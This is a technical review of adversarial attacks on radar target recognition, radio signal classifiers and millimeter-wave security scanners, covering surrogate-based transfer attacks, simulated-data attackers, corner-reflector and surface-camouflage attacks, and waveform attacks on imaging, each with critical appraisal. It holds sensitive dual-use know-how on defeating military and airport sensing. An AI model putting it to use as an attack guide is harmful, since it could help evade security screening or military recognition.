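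Single-surrogate tests can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker might combine several surrogates, or prepare a separate perturbation on each and try them in turn. If three perturbations each had a 24.5% chance of success and failed independently, at least one would work in 57% of cases. The actual rate is probably lower, because a victim that resists one perturbation is more likely to resist the others, as the Transformers did in the jamming tests. The studies could have measured this rate from their existing results by counting the inputs that at least one surrogate's perturbation fooled, but they report only the separate rates.

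Estimating the risk from an outsider would require training the surrogate on data that the outsider could collect or simulate, as Peng and colleagues did for SAR images.

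## Radar images: attacks with and without the victim's data

An outsider can guess the design of a SAR target-recognition network much more easily than they can obtain its training images. Collecting real training images of a tank requires a radar on an aircraft or satellite, a tank within its view, and a record of which vehicle stood where. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, note that radar images cost more to collect than photographs, and that a system meant to recognise an opponent's vehicles may have only a handful of examples to learn from. The owner of such images is unlikely to publish them, but the attacker usually owns the vehicles they show and can therefore measure or simulate those vehicles.

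### MSTAR

Most researchers have no access to secret images, so they use the public MSTAR dataset. Gao and colleagues list 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images. Thirteen of them used MSTAR, and nine tested only white-box attacks.

The MSTAR images date from the 1990s. A Sandia National Laboratories radar, operating at around 10 GHz with a resolution of about 30 cm, imaged ten types of mostly Soviet vehicle from all sides. Researchers usually train on 2,747 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on 2,426 taken at 15 degrees. This standard selection includes only one individual vehicle of each type, so a network is trained and tested on the same T-72, for example, from almost the same downward angle.

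If the surrogate and the victim model both learn from MSTAR, they have seen the same ten vehicles on the same ground. They may have picked up the same accidental clues, including the background that Zhang and colleagues found such networks rely on. A perturbation that exploits one of these clues will transfer between the two networks, but an outsider's own images might not contain the clue. The problem also occurs outside radar. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that transfer attacks described as black-box often depend on the victim image classifier's training set and its number of classes.

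### Transfer between networks trained on MSTAR

With shared data, transfer rates can be very high. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *TAN*, train two networks against each other. The generator turns a clean image x into an attacked image x̃ in a single pass. The attenuator A then alters the attacked image slightly, trying to make the surrogate recognise the vehicle again. The generator's loss for untargeted attacks is

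L = −¼ log[1 − p(x̃)] − ¼ log[1 − p(A(x̃))] + ½‖x̃ − x‖₂,

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct class. The first term is small if the attacked image fools the surrogate, the second is small if it still does so after the attenuator's changes, and the third keeps the perturbation small. The attenuator's own loss favours correct answers on both clean and attacked images, again with small changes. The generator learns from three batches of images for every one that the attenuator learns from.

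The attenuator serves the same purpose as the random input transformations in other transfer attacks, but it searches for the changes that weaken the perturbation most. Du and colleagues expect a perturbation that still works after these changes to work on other networks too.

Each of six standard networks trained on MSTAR served as the surrogate for attacks on the other five. Averaged over the 30 pairs, the new method caused the victims to misclassify 86% of the attacked images. The best of six older methods, a variant of MI-FGSM, reached 69% with perturbations of similar size. In targeted attacks, the new method averaged 64% and the best older one 33%. These figures include the tenth of cases in which the vehicle already belonged to the chosen class, so an attack that did nothing would score 10%.

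The new method's advantage over the older one depended on the surrogate. With a DenseNet surrogate, the new method fooled the victims in 91% of cases, compared with 84% for the older one. With the much smaller ShuffleNet, the rates were 80% and 50%. The new method therefore helps most when the attacker has chosen a poor surrogate. Du and colleagues say their attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim. It does not need the victim's weights or architecture, but in their tests the surrogate, the generator and the victims all depended on the MSTAR dataset.

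SAR images have a grain called speckle because each pixel adds up echoes from many small reflectors, which reinforce or cancel one another at random. A perturbation fitted to one pattern of speckle may fail on another, so one attack reconstructs the speckle to improve transfer. Another approach disturbs the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final output, because different networks may respond to similar features there. Peng and colleagues tested an attack of this second kind, taken from research on photographs, and it fooled victims in 79% of cases when the surrogate was trained on the same images as the victims.

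### Vehicle, shadow and background

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, asked which part of an image matters most for transfer. They divided MSTAR images into the vehicle, the radar shadow behind it and the background, which they call speckle. They restricted four common attacks to one region at a time, with a VGG16 network as the surrogate and seven other networks as victims. They counted only attacked images that had fooled the surrogate, so their transfer rates are higher than they would be over all images.

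Perturbing the background fooled the victim models in 33.32% of cases, compared with 8.64% for the shadow and 4.88% for the vehicle. Kim, Han and colleagues conclude that attacks on the vehicle, the region with the most information, overfit to the surrogate model.

A simpler explanation is that the background is much larger. FGSM and PGD limit the change to each pixel, so a perturbation can have more energy in a larger region. If the vehicle covers 5% of the image and the background 90%, the background perturbation can have 18 times the energy. The experiment used the same attack settings for every region, so it cannot separate the effect of a region's information from the effect of its area.

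The averages also combine attacks that behave very differently. With FGSM and PGD, changing the whole image raised transfer by about 61 percentage points compared with changing only the vehicle, but with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner the difference was about 2 points. These last two attacks search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so that change may not fool a network with a slightly different decision boundary.

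Changes to the vehicle alone transferred worst, which is discouraging for a physical attacker because a crew can alter its own vehicle much more easily than the surrounding field. Changing the vehicle and its shadow together worked better.

### An attacker with simulated images

Peng and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need shared data. Their attacker knows the structure of its own vehicles and the statistics of the ground around them. It can also learn the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence reports and intercepted signals, or from the orbit if the radar is on a satellite. This information is enough to simulate SAR images. The attacker trains a surrogate on the simulated images and computes perturbations on them, without ever seeing the victim model or a measured image.

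The experiment used SAMPLE, a public collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 measured images of ten vehicles. Each measured image is paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Peng and colleagues trained eleven victim models on the measured images, including small networks for mobile devices, large convolutional networks and transformers. For each pair, they computed a perturbation on the simulated image, added it to the measured one and checked whether the victim misclassified the result. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range.

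Random noise of the same maximum size caused errors in about 0.1% of cases, so nearly all the attack's success comes from the perturbation's pattern. Few other radar transfer studies report this control.

The table compares this attacker with one whose surrogate is trained on the victims' own measured images. Both attackers use a ResNet-18 surrogate, and the rates are averages over the victim models.

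| Attack | With measured images | With simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.87% | 24.97% |
| Translation-invariant attack, which allows for small shifts of the image | 78.67% | 42.50% |
| Generator trained on the surrogate's answers | 79.53% | 39.50% |
| Generator trained on the surrogate's intermediate layers | 79.01% | 41.09% |
| Universal perturbation that raises the loss | 47.48% | 28.15% |
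| Universal perturbation that moves the output away from the clean one | 47.99% | 25.69% |

Without the measured images, each attack lost 41 to 52% of its success rate, a drop of 36 to 40 percentage points for the strongest attacks.

This drop comes partly from training the surrogate on simulated images and partly from computing each perturbation on a simulated image instead of the one under attack. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The comparison also favors the attacker with measured images. Peng and colleagues had so little data that they used all of it for training, so the surrogate and the victims learned from exactly the same images, and the attacks used those images too. An attacker with only half of these images would probably do less well.

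Knowing the victim's architecture did not reliably make up for lacking its data. PGD attacks built on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on simulated images fooled the ResNet-18 victim in only 20% of cases, less than that surrogate's average over all eleven victims. When the surrogate and victim were both ConvNeXt, a newer design, the rate was 82%.

### How the transferability estimation attack works

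Peng and colleagues then tried to improve the surrogate without using any measured data. Transfer depends on how well the surrogate's gradient, here on the simulated image, agrees with the victim's gradient on the measured one. The attacker cannot compute the victim's gradient, so the transferability estimation attack (TEA) replaces this comparison with two that need only the surrogate and simulated images:

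D = cos(∇L*(x), ∇L*(x + n))

M = cos(∇L*(x), ∇L(x)).

Here x is a simulated image, n is random noise, L is the loss of the original surrogate and L* is the loss of the improved one. D measures whether the gradient stays similar when the image changes, using the noisy copy in place of the unseen measured image. M measures how far the improved surrogate differs from the original. M is needed because the original's gradient already agrees slightly with the victims' gradients on most images, and a surrogate tuned only for D could lose that agreement.

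The attack has three stages, which follow the surrogate's ordinary training on simulated images. In the first, the attacker trains the surrogate for another 20 passes through the data, using the usual loss minus D. The surrogate keeps learning to recognise vehicles, but its gradients become less sensitive to noise.

In the second stage the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts two features of the architecture. One is the activation function, which most networks apply after each layer. The usual choice sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. TEA replaces it with the smooth curve

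(1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

where z is the number that enters the function and a smaller β makes the bend more gradual. The other feature is specific to networks such as ResNet, in which each block adds its output to its own input. TEA multiplies the block's output by a factor ξ between 0 and 1 before the addition. An automatic search tries 50 combinations of β and ξ and keeps the one with the highest average of D and M.

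In the third stage the attacker runs PGD, or any other attack, on the improved surrogate.

To check the estimate, Peng and colleagues built 100 versions of the fine-tuned ResNet-18 with random β and ξ, and compared the average of D and M with the success rate on the real victims. The correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for D alone. An attacker can thus rank versions of one surrogate fairly well without using queries to test them on the victim.

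### How much of the gap TEA closes

With PGD, the improved surrogates did almost as well as ordinary surrogates trained on the victims' data.

| Surrogate | Measured images | Simulated images | Simulated images and TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.57% | 17.63% | 46.10% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35% | 39.02% | 52.72% |

The PGD results understate the gap, however. With the translation-invariant attack and a ResNet-18, TEA raised the rate from 42.50% to 56.23%, still 22 points below the 78.67% that the attacker with measured images reached without TEA. That attacker could presumably improve their surrogate as well.

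The rates behind the averages also varied widely between victims. With PGD and the improved ResNet-18, the rate was 29% against MobileNetV2 and 68% against ConvNeXt. Results also varied between training runs. Over five runs, the ResNet-18 averaged 45.22%, slightly below the 47.36% in the main comparison.

A surrogate can become more accurate on measured images while its attacks transfer less well. Training the ResNet-18 on noisy simulated images raised its accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91% but lowered its transfer rate from 25% to 18%. TEA lowered the accuracy to 47% and raised the transfer rate to 45%. So even if a network trained on simulations recognises real vehicles poorly, a defender cannot assume that attacks built on it are harmless.

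Adding artificial speckle to the simulated training images or blurring them did not reduce transfer, but training the surrogate and the victims on different random 70% subsets of the data did. Peng and colleagues suggest that the vehicle's electromagnetic structure matters more than image quality.

These results suggest that an attacker who has only simulated data could succeed roughly half the time with a pixel-level attack on ten known vehicles. They come from one collection, which pairs every simulated image with a measured image from the same angle and covers only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle.

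### Universal perturbations from mismatched vehicles

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), gave the attacker even less information. The surrogates were trained on SARSIM, a public set of images simulated from computer models of vehicles, with grass and roads as backgrounds. The attacks used universal perturbations against eight networks trained on MSTAR. SARSIM's ten simulated objects came from seven types of vehicle, so they could not match MSTAR's ten types one to one.

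One such perturbation changed the eight victims' answers in 64.6% of cases on average, with the same limit of 16/255 per pixel. This is more than twice the rate of the universal attacks in Peng and colleagues' later test, although the vehicles matched less well. The two studies used different victims, images and counting rules, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of perturbation may explain more, because the experimenters combined eight surrogates with several attack algorithms, and 64.6% appears to be the result for one of the best combinations. An outsider could not have identified that combination in advance.

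The perturbation worked mainly by pushing images towards a few classes, so vehicles already in those classes mostly kept their correct label. An attacker might find that the perturbation disguises its trucks but not its tanks, and would struggle to predict this from simulation.

One of the algorithms needs no images once the surrogate is trained. It searches for the perturbation that most strongly activates the surrogate's layers when it is the only input. This activity is meant to drown out the features of the real vehicle. The attacker still needs simulated images to train the surrogate, unless someone else has already trained one.

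Newer work has mostly improved the attack algorithms without addressing what data the attacker has. *MAS-PD* adapts transfer attacks to vision transformers and again uses MSTAR. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) tries to make unseen networks give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, using a training method that usually helps networks generalise. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* comes closer to addressing the data problem because it assumes the attacker has only a few SAR images. This is a realistic middle case for someone who has, for example, flown a radar over their own vehicles once.

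### Published models as surrogates

An attacker can also download a surrogate, because Peng and colleagues published their code and the weights of their models trained on SAMPLE.

The risk would be greater if the victim began as a public model. According to Gao and colleagues, designers who have few radar images often adapt a network trained on photographs. The adapted network may stay close to the original, and an attacker who guessed which network the designers started from would have a surrogate that shares some of the victim's training. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) examines this practice for aerial and satellite images in general. It describes the usual substitute-model attack as needing part of the victim's data and access to its predictions. An attacker who downloaded the original network might not need either the data or the access.

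Few tests, if any, have measured how well a published SAR model works as a surrogate against a victim trained on other data. Such a test would need only a public model, a victim adapted from it on separate images, and a second victim unrelated to that model as a control.

### From pixels to echoes

All these success rates come from attacks that change the pixels of a finished image. SAR processing calculates a complex number c for each pixel, and the networks in these tests take in only its amplitude |c|. A perturbation makes some pixels brighter and others darker, but an attacker in the field can only add a signal d to the echo, which changes the pixel to |c + d|.

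As with a ship's noise, removing energy is harder than adding it, because removal requires d to have nearly the opposite phase to c. If the phase between them is random, the average power is |c|² + |d|², so the pixel becomes brighter on average. A PGD perturbation typically darkens about as many pixels as it brightens, so an attacker who cannot control the phase would lose much of the pattern.

Simulation does not supply this phase. Because the signal travels to the reflector and back, moving a reflector 7.5 mm towards a 10 GHz radar reverses the phase of its echo. A computer model of a tank might come close to this accuracy for the largest metal surfaces. For grass, which produces most of the speckle, a simulation can reproduce the statistics but not the phase of any particular pixel. An attacker with only simulation therefore knows least about the echo from the background, which is where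 perturbations transferred best in Kim, Han and colleagues' test.

The vehicle's position in the image also matters. In the tests on SAMPLE, each perturbation was added to a measured image that showed the vehicle from the same angle and in nearly the same place. A real system has to find the vehicle in a much larger scene and cut out the part that the network classifies. Gao and colleagues note that detection and recognition often form a single system, and list attacks on such systems as an open problem. A perturbation strong enough to change the vehicle's label might also shift the cut or make the software miss the vehicle, which could help the attacker even more.

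## Simulated physics: channels, reflectors and viewing angles

An attacker outside the radar can place an object in the scene or transmit a signal. If the attacker positions a metal reflector, for example, the perturbation that reaches the network also depends on propagation, the antenna and the imaging algorithm. The attacker therefore needs to simulate the whole path from the reflector to the network. If every step of the simulation is differentiable, backpropagation can continue past the network's input to the reflector's position. Otherwise, the attacker can try many positions and keep those that raise the loss most.

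The simulation also needs values the attacker does not know in advance, such as the radar's viewing angle. Attackers usually simulate many possible values and look for an attack that works well on average across them.

### Optimising over many conditions

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this approach for photographs and solid objects under the name expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier attacks on image classifiers tended to fail when the camera saw the altered picture from another angle. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) gives the attacker's new problem as

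maximise E_{t∼T}[P(y′ | t(x′))] subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(x), t(x′))] < ε.

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one and y′ is the wrong answer. The change t, such as a rotation, comes at random from a range T, and the attacker can't control it. P is the probability that the network assigns to y′, and d measures how much the two images differ after the change. At each step, the attacker estimates the average gradient from new random values of t, as with the random transformations in transfer attacks.

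In a transfer attack, T only has to stop the perturbation from fitting one network too closely, so its changes need not be realistic. In EOT, T should match the conditions in which the attack will take place. The attack fails in conditions that too narrow a T leaves out, but if T is too wide, a single perturbation has to work in so many conditions that it may work poorly in all of them.

Averaging does not help when a weak perturbation could arrive with any phase ψ. If the network is roughly linear around the input, the loss changes in proportion to cos(ψ − ψ₀), where ψ₀ is the best phase for the attacker. This change averages to zero over all phases, whichever perturbation the attacker chooses. The attacker can instead send the perturbation together with their own false echoes, so that both arrive with the same phase, as Xing and colleagues do in their simulated receiver. The attacker can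 also make the signal much stronger than the real echo. If a reflector's echo has ten times the amplitude of the ground's echo in the same pixel, the sum has 9 to 11 times the amplitude of the ground's echo, whatever the phase.

The choice of T can also make an attack look more physical than it is. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that subtracts brightness from a patch of a SAR image to fool object detectors. It uses EOT with random cropping, rotation and brightness changes, all applied to the finished image. Rotating a SAR image by 30 degrees also rotates the vehicle's shadow. A radar that views the vehicle from a direction 30 degrees away illuminates different surfaces, and the shadow still points away from the radar.

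### Adding scatterers and repainting surfaces

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, took an early step from pixels towards objects. Their attack, SMGAA, adds the echoes of a few imaginary reflecting objects, or scatterers, to a SAR image. It uses a standard model in which the total echo is the sum of the echoes from separate scatterers. Leaving out the factors for a scatterer's length and for how its brightness varies with angle, each one contributes

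E(f, φ) = A (jf/f₀)^α exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)],

where f is the frequency, f₀ the radar's centre frequency, φ the viewing angle and c the speed of light. A is the scatterer's strength, x and y are its position, and α depends on its shape. The exponential gives the phase that the wave picks up on its way to the scatterer and back. Software computes E for all the frequencies and angles that the radar uses and turns the result into an image by a Fourier transform. The scatterer then appears as a bright spot with the faint side lobes of a real one.

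SMGAA searches for the most harmful scatterer parameters. It starts from several candidates on the vehicle and in its shadow, moves them in steps of random size and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum. In tests on MSTAR, it fooled eight networks in 53.7% of cases on average with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. Random noise and common image filters weakened it less than they weakened pixel attacks. Peng, Peng and colleagues trained a network on SMGAA's images, which raised its accuracy under attack by more than 40 percentage points. Training on pixel attacks barely helped against scatterers, so a network's resistance to pixel attacks poorly predicts its resistance to reflectors.

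SMGAA still assumes conditions that an attacker in the field would not have. *SAIPAS* lists it among attacks that assume a known viewing angle and perfectly aligned reflectors. SMGAA can also place scatterers in the radar shadow, where a real reflector would receive no signal to send back.

Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, change the vehicle's surface instead. They start from a three-dimensional computer model made of thousands of small facets. Each facet has one coefficient for mirror-like reflection and another for diffuse reflection. The attack blends both with the values of the surroundings,

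F′ = (1 − b) F_vehicle + b F_background,

and adjusts b for each facet. A program called RaySAR traces radar rays through the scene, including several bounces and the parts of the vehicle that hide one another, and produces the image. RaySAR has no gradient, so Cui and colleagues change a batch of facets slightly, run the simulation again and estimate the gradient from the change in the loss.

One attack optimised the surface of a T-72 tank over 36 directions and was tested on networks of different designs. After 25 passes, its success rate was 100% against a DenseNet, 83% against a ResNet50, and 17% and 31% against two transformers. Success depended as much on the vehicle as on the network. Against a ResNet50, the attack succeeded on every image of a BRDM-2 scout car but had no effect on any image of a BTR-60 troop carrier.

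Cui and colleagues then imaged the altered tank from all 360 degrees around it. Averaged over ten networks, the attack's success rate was 84.17% for directions between 0 and 59 degrees and 48.00% between 120 and 179 degrees. Surfaces optimised on one network also worked on others, sometimes better than on the original. But the networks were all trained on images from the same simulator, at one-degree intervals, recognised unaltered vehicles perfectly, and were never tested on measured images.

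It is also unclear how much this attack depends on the networks' particular weaknesses. It may work partly by blending the tank into its background, as ordinary camouflage does. Random changes to the coefficients caused few errors, so the choice of b matters, but Cui and colleagues report no comparison with a tank whose whole surface reflected as weakly as the ground. To reproduce the optimised version, an attacker would need materials with a chosen reflectivity for each of thousands of facets.

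### SAIPAS: reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

SAIPAS uses corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles to one another. A wave that enters the corner bounces off the plates and returns to where it came from, so even a small reflector produces a strong radar echo. Each reflector works only for radars within a quarter-circle in front of it, so four reflectors, each facing a different quarter, cover all horizontal directions.

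The attacker knows the network and the radar's specifications but not its viewing angle. The problem is a version of EOT:

maximise (1/N) Σₙ L(f(O(S, aₙ) + O(R, aₙ)), y).

S is the scene with the vehicle, R is the set of reflectors, aₙ is one of N viewing directions, and O is the imaging process. The simulation traces up to three bounces inside each reflector, then demodulates the echo and forms the image. The vehicle's part of the image, O(S, aₙ), comes from MSTAR. Adding it to the reflectors' part is valid if the software adds complex images, because the imaging process is linear. The network's input amplitudes do not add in this way, and the paper's description does not make entirely clear when the addition happens.

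With four reflectors, the attack has 13 variables, which are each reflector's position and tilt plus one angle that rotates the whole set. A genetic algorithm keeps 40 arrangements, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this 60 times, so it tests 2,400 arrangements for each type of vehicle. The search normally uses images spaced 10 degrees apart, and the researchers measure success on the remaining images.

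The paper describes this as a white-box attack, but the genetic algorithm uses only the network's score for the correct class, not its gradients. An attacker who could query a copy of the network but not inspect it could run the same search, which would take about 170,000 queries for a vehicle imaged at two depression angles.

The main victim model was AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR. The fooling rate is the share of images the network recognised correctly before the attack but gets wrong after it, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

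| Reflectors and conditions | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Four, random positions and tilts, still facing four quarters | 7.4% |
| Four, each free to face any direction | 47.3% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |
| Four, optimised on images 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |

The random arrangement is a useful control because it shows that bright spots near the vehicle rarely fool AConvNet by themselves. The third row is surprising because freely turning reflectors can form every arrangement that evenly spaced ones can. The larger search space made good arrangements harder to find, and the resulting arrangements left some directions uncovered. Better optimisation might therefore raise the other rates. Differential evolution, a different search method, reached only 48.60% before tuning, compared with 63.6% for the genetic algorithm.

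Three reflectors cover three quarters of the circle. Losing only the uncovered quarter would have lowered the rate to about 52%, but it fell to 40.7%, so the remaining reflectors were also less effective in the directions they covered.

The viewing angle is unknown mostly in the horizontal direction, because the images of seven of the ten vehicles came from only two downward angles, 15 and 17 degrees. The other three vehicles also had images from 30 or 45 degrees. The attacker also optimised the reflectors on measured images of the same vehicle on the same ground as in the test. An attacker who knows only that the tank will stand in some field has less information.

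Some knowledge of the angle helps a great deal. In another test, the attacker pointed a single reflector in the radar's estimated direction. When the estimate was exact, the rate reached 99.2%, measured on the same image used for the optimisation. When the estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate fell to 47.3%. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an attacker's estimate for them may often be closer to exact than to 45 degrees off, but an aircraft can choose its approach.

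The transfer test used AConvNet and four general image classifiers, each in turn as surrogate and victim. Reflectors optimised on AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older and simple design, in 76.9% of cases, compared with 69.1% for AConvNet itself. Reflectors optimised on the other surrogates worked less well on networks other than their own. MobileNetV2 was the hardest victim to fool, whichever surrogate was used. It had also resisted pixel attacks well in Peng and colleagues' tests with simulated training images.

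The random control appears to cover only AConvNet, so AlexNet's high rate may partly reflect a sensitivity to any bright spot. The five networks also shared the MSTAR data, an advantage an outside attacker would lack. The attack includes nothing designed to improve transfer, so an obvious next step would be to average over several surrogates as well as several angles.

The simulation's largest physical omission is probably the vehicle's own shadow. At a downward angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.3 m high hides the ground behind it for almost 9 m. In the published example, all four reflectors stand within 4 m of the scene's centre, so the vehicle could hide some of them from directions in which the simulation shows them as bright. The simulation also leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull. The search doesn't check whether a position is usable, so it could put a reflector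 on a hatch or in front of a sight. If the reflectors are on the ground, the crew has to set them up again when the vehicle moves.

### A surrogate trained in another place

Reflectors send back the radar's own pulse. An attacker who transmits a signal has to account for its separate path to the receiver, which studies of radio communication have examined in more detail than studies of radar. Kim and colleagues tested attacks on modulation recognition through a simulated channel with fading, in which reflections strengthen or weaken each sample at random. At low power, an attack designed without accounting for the channel was hardly better than no attack.

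They also tested an attacker who knew only the statistics of the channel. This attacker draws many random channels, computes a perturbation for each and keeps the direction that the perturbations have most in common. The method combines finished perturbations, whereas EOT averages the loss or its gradient during the search. In this simulation, a universal perturbation made with 40 recorded inputs and exact knowledge of the channel did better than any attack that relied on the channel's statistics. Also withholding the victim's weights made little further difference, although the surrogate had the same design as the victim.

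In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), the same group then studied an attacker that must also collect its training data through the air. A radio uses a neural network to decide from 16 I/Q samples whether a distant emitter is active, and transmits only if the channel seems free. The attacker wants the radio to mistake the emitter's signal for noise. To train a surrogate, the attacker records the emitter from its own position and watches the radio. If the radio transmits, the attacker labels the recording "noise", and otherwise "signal".

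The emitter and the victim's receiver are one unit of distance apart. The attacker occupies seven positions in turn.

| Position | Distance to the emitter | Distance to the victim's receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| A4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A6 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| A7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

From A1 to A4, the attacker stays equally far from the emitter and can use the same surrogate, so only the perturbation's path changes. As the attacker moved away from the victim's receiver, it needed more power to reach its best success rate. The simulation may exaggerate this increase. As printed, the formula applies the path-loss exponent to the amplitude, so tripling the distance adds about 26 dB of loss. If the exponent applied to the power, as is usual, the added loss would be 13 dB.

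The perturbation travels the same distance from attacker positions A1 and A5 to A7, but the attacker's training data differ. The best success rate fell as the attacker moved away from the emitter. At A5, the attacker and victim are equally far from the emitter, so their data have the same statistics, yet the attacker did better at A1, which is closer to the emitter. Matching the victim's conditions is therefore not always the best choice. Cleaner recordings at A1 may have produced a better surrogate.

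Changing the surrogate's architecture made almost no difference, although architecture is the usual concern in transfer tests, which often vary it while keeping the data the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that transfer between networks on a computer is weak evidence of transfer over the air.

When the attacker transmitted at full power, success rose and then fell as the available power increased, because a strong perturbation is itself a signal and the attack aimed to make the radio detect only noise. Using the surrogate to choose the power worked less well than transmitting at full power. The tests of position also gave the attacker an advantage, since it knew both the path to the victim and the victim's exact input. When it had to compute the perturbation from its own recording instead, success dropped, and it fell further as power increased.

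These experiments concern communication signals, and their lesson applies best to passive receivers. A waveform recogniser, a passive sonar and a direction-finding array all observe a distant source, which an attacker can record from another place. The attacker's recordings will have different noise, fading and reflections, so a surrogate trained on them will differ from the target model.

Only part of the lesson applies to a radar that classifies its own echoes. A receiver on the target picks up the radar's pulse but not the echo as the radar receives it. To collect comparable data, the attacker would need its own radar and similar objects to observe at similar distances. A radar with a narrow beam and a clear view also has less fading than the simulated channel. A tenfold increase in distance weakens the radar's echo by 40 dB, because the wave spreads out on both legs of the trip, but weakens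 a signal that the target transmits by only 20 dB. Finally, the attacker can label every recording of a radio by observing whether it transmits or stays silent, but a radar rarely provides such labels.

### Forging the input of an imaging scanner

In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) attack the step that turns a millimeter-wave scanner's echoes into an image. Airports use such scanners to look for weapons under clothing. In the paper's set-up, a small radar moves across a 25 by 25 cm square, about 23 cm from the object, and records echoes at 31,250 positions. As in SAR, a computer combines these echoes into an image. A second radar near the object sends the attack signal.

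An emitter has far more freedom here than against an array whose antennas all receive at once. A moving radar records its positions one after another, so the emitter can change its signal in between. The measurements become

y = Hα + y_atk + v,

where α is the object's reflectivity at each point, H describes propagation, v is noise, and the attacker chooses each of the 31,250 entries of y_atk separately. Dorje and colleagues find the attacker's complex weights w by minimising

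‖image(w) − wanted image‖² + λ‖w‖²,

with λ controlling the power. The wanted image is either blank, to hide the object, or a picture of another object.

The threat model is white-box and requires a lot of the attacker. The attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and waveform, and can observe or reconstruct the echoes the scanner receives. It synchronizes its transmissions exactly with the scanner's but cannot touch the scanner's hardware or software. Dorje and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy an identical scanner to learn the echoes.

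They tested five classical and five deep-learning imaging algorithms on ten objects. The table gives averages for each group. Power is relative to the scanner's signal, and similarity is a structural index that equals 1 for identical images. The last row is the mean of the published values for the individual algorithms.

| Attack | Classical algorithms | Learned algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the object: power used | 0.23 | 4.6 |
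| Hide the object: similarity to a blank image | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Swap the object: power used | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Swap the object: similarity to the wanted image | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Hide the object with power limited to 0.1: similarity to a blank image | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Dorje and colleagues attacked the classical algorithms directly and found the learned ones harder to fool. The classical method held up better in Wang and Sahay's study, but they never attacked it directly. The weakness of the classical algorithms is unsurprising, because the simplest one multiplies y by a fixed matrix, so an attacker can erase the object by sending the exact negative of its echo.

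The comparison between the two groups is not entirely fair, however, because three of the learned algorithms came with weights that worked only on simulated data, and Dorje and colleagues trained the other two on simulated data. The power figures are perturbation-to-signal ratios relative to the signal the scanner transmits, not to the echo. The formula for the attack signal also doesn't account for weakening with distance, so it is unclear how much power a real emitter would need.

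Phase is a bigger obstacle. At around 79 GHz, the wavelength is 3.8 mm. To cancel 99% of an echo's power, the attack signal must be within about 6 degrees of the right phase, and changing the emitter's distance by just 0.06 mm shifts the phase by that much. A breathing passenger moves much more than that. Recordings from an identical scanner would give the attacker the form of the echoes but not their phases at the moment of the scan.

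Dorje and colleagues recorded about 40,000 attack waveforms with real hardware but simulated the attacks, because low-cost radars cannot keep time precisely enough. They also tested random weights, which require no knowledge of the echoes. At ten times the scanner's power, these wiped out the classical images almost completely and damaged the learned ones less. This attack is closer to ordinary jamming, and a security officer would probably notice that the passenger was missing from the screen. The study reports no transfer from one imaging algorithm to another and no test of a network that classifies the resulting images.

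### Whether success falls as physics is added

The simulations include different parts of the physics, so a higher success rate in one study may only mean that it left out more.

| Study | Effects included | Effects left out |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: SMGAA | Echoes of simple shapes, image formation, side lobes | Unknown viewing angle, shadows, bounces between scatterer and vehicle |
| Cui and colleagues: vehicle surfaces | Several bounces, hidden surfaces, changing direction | Measured images, the limits of real materials |
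| *SAIPAS*: reflectors | Brightness by angle, bounces inside the reflector, image formation | Shadows, bounces between reflector and hull, flight errors, clutter, rough surfaces |
| Kim and colleagues: surrogate positions | Fading, path loss, random losses behind obstacles, noise | Delayed reflections, movement |
| Dorje and colleagues: scanner | Measured waveforms, curved wavefronts, image formation | Movement of the passenger, live synchronisation |

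Within a single study, attacks usually succeed less often when the attacker does not know a condition, such as the viewing angle in SAIPAS or the channel in the attacks on modulation recognition. Optimising the attack over many conditions recovers part of the loss, as SAIPAS did with four reflectors.

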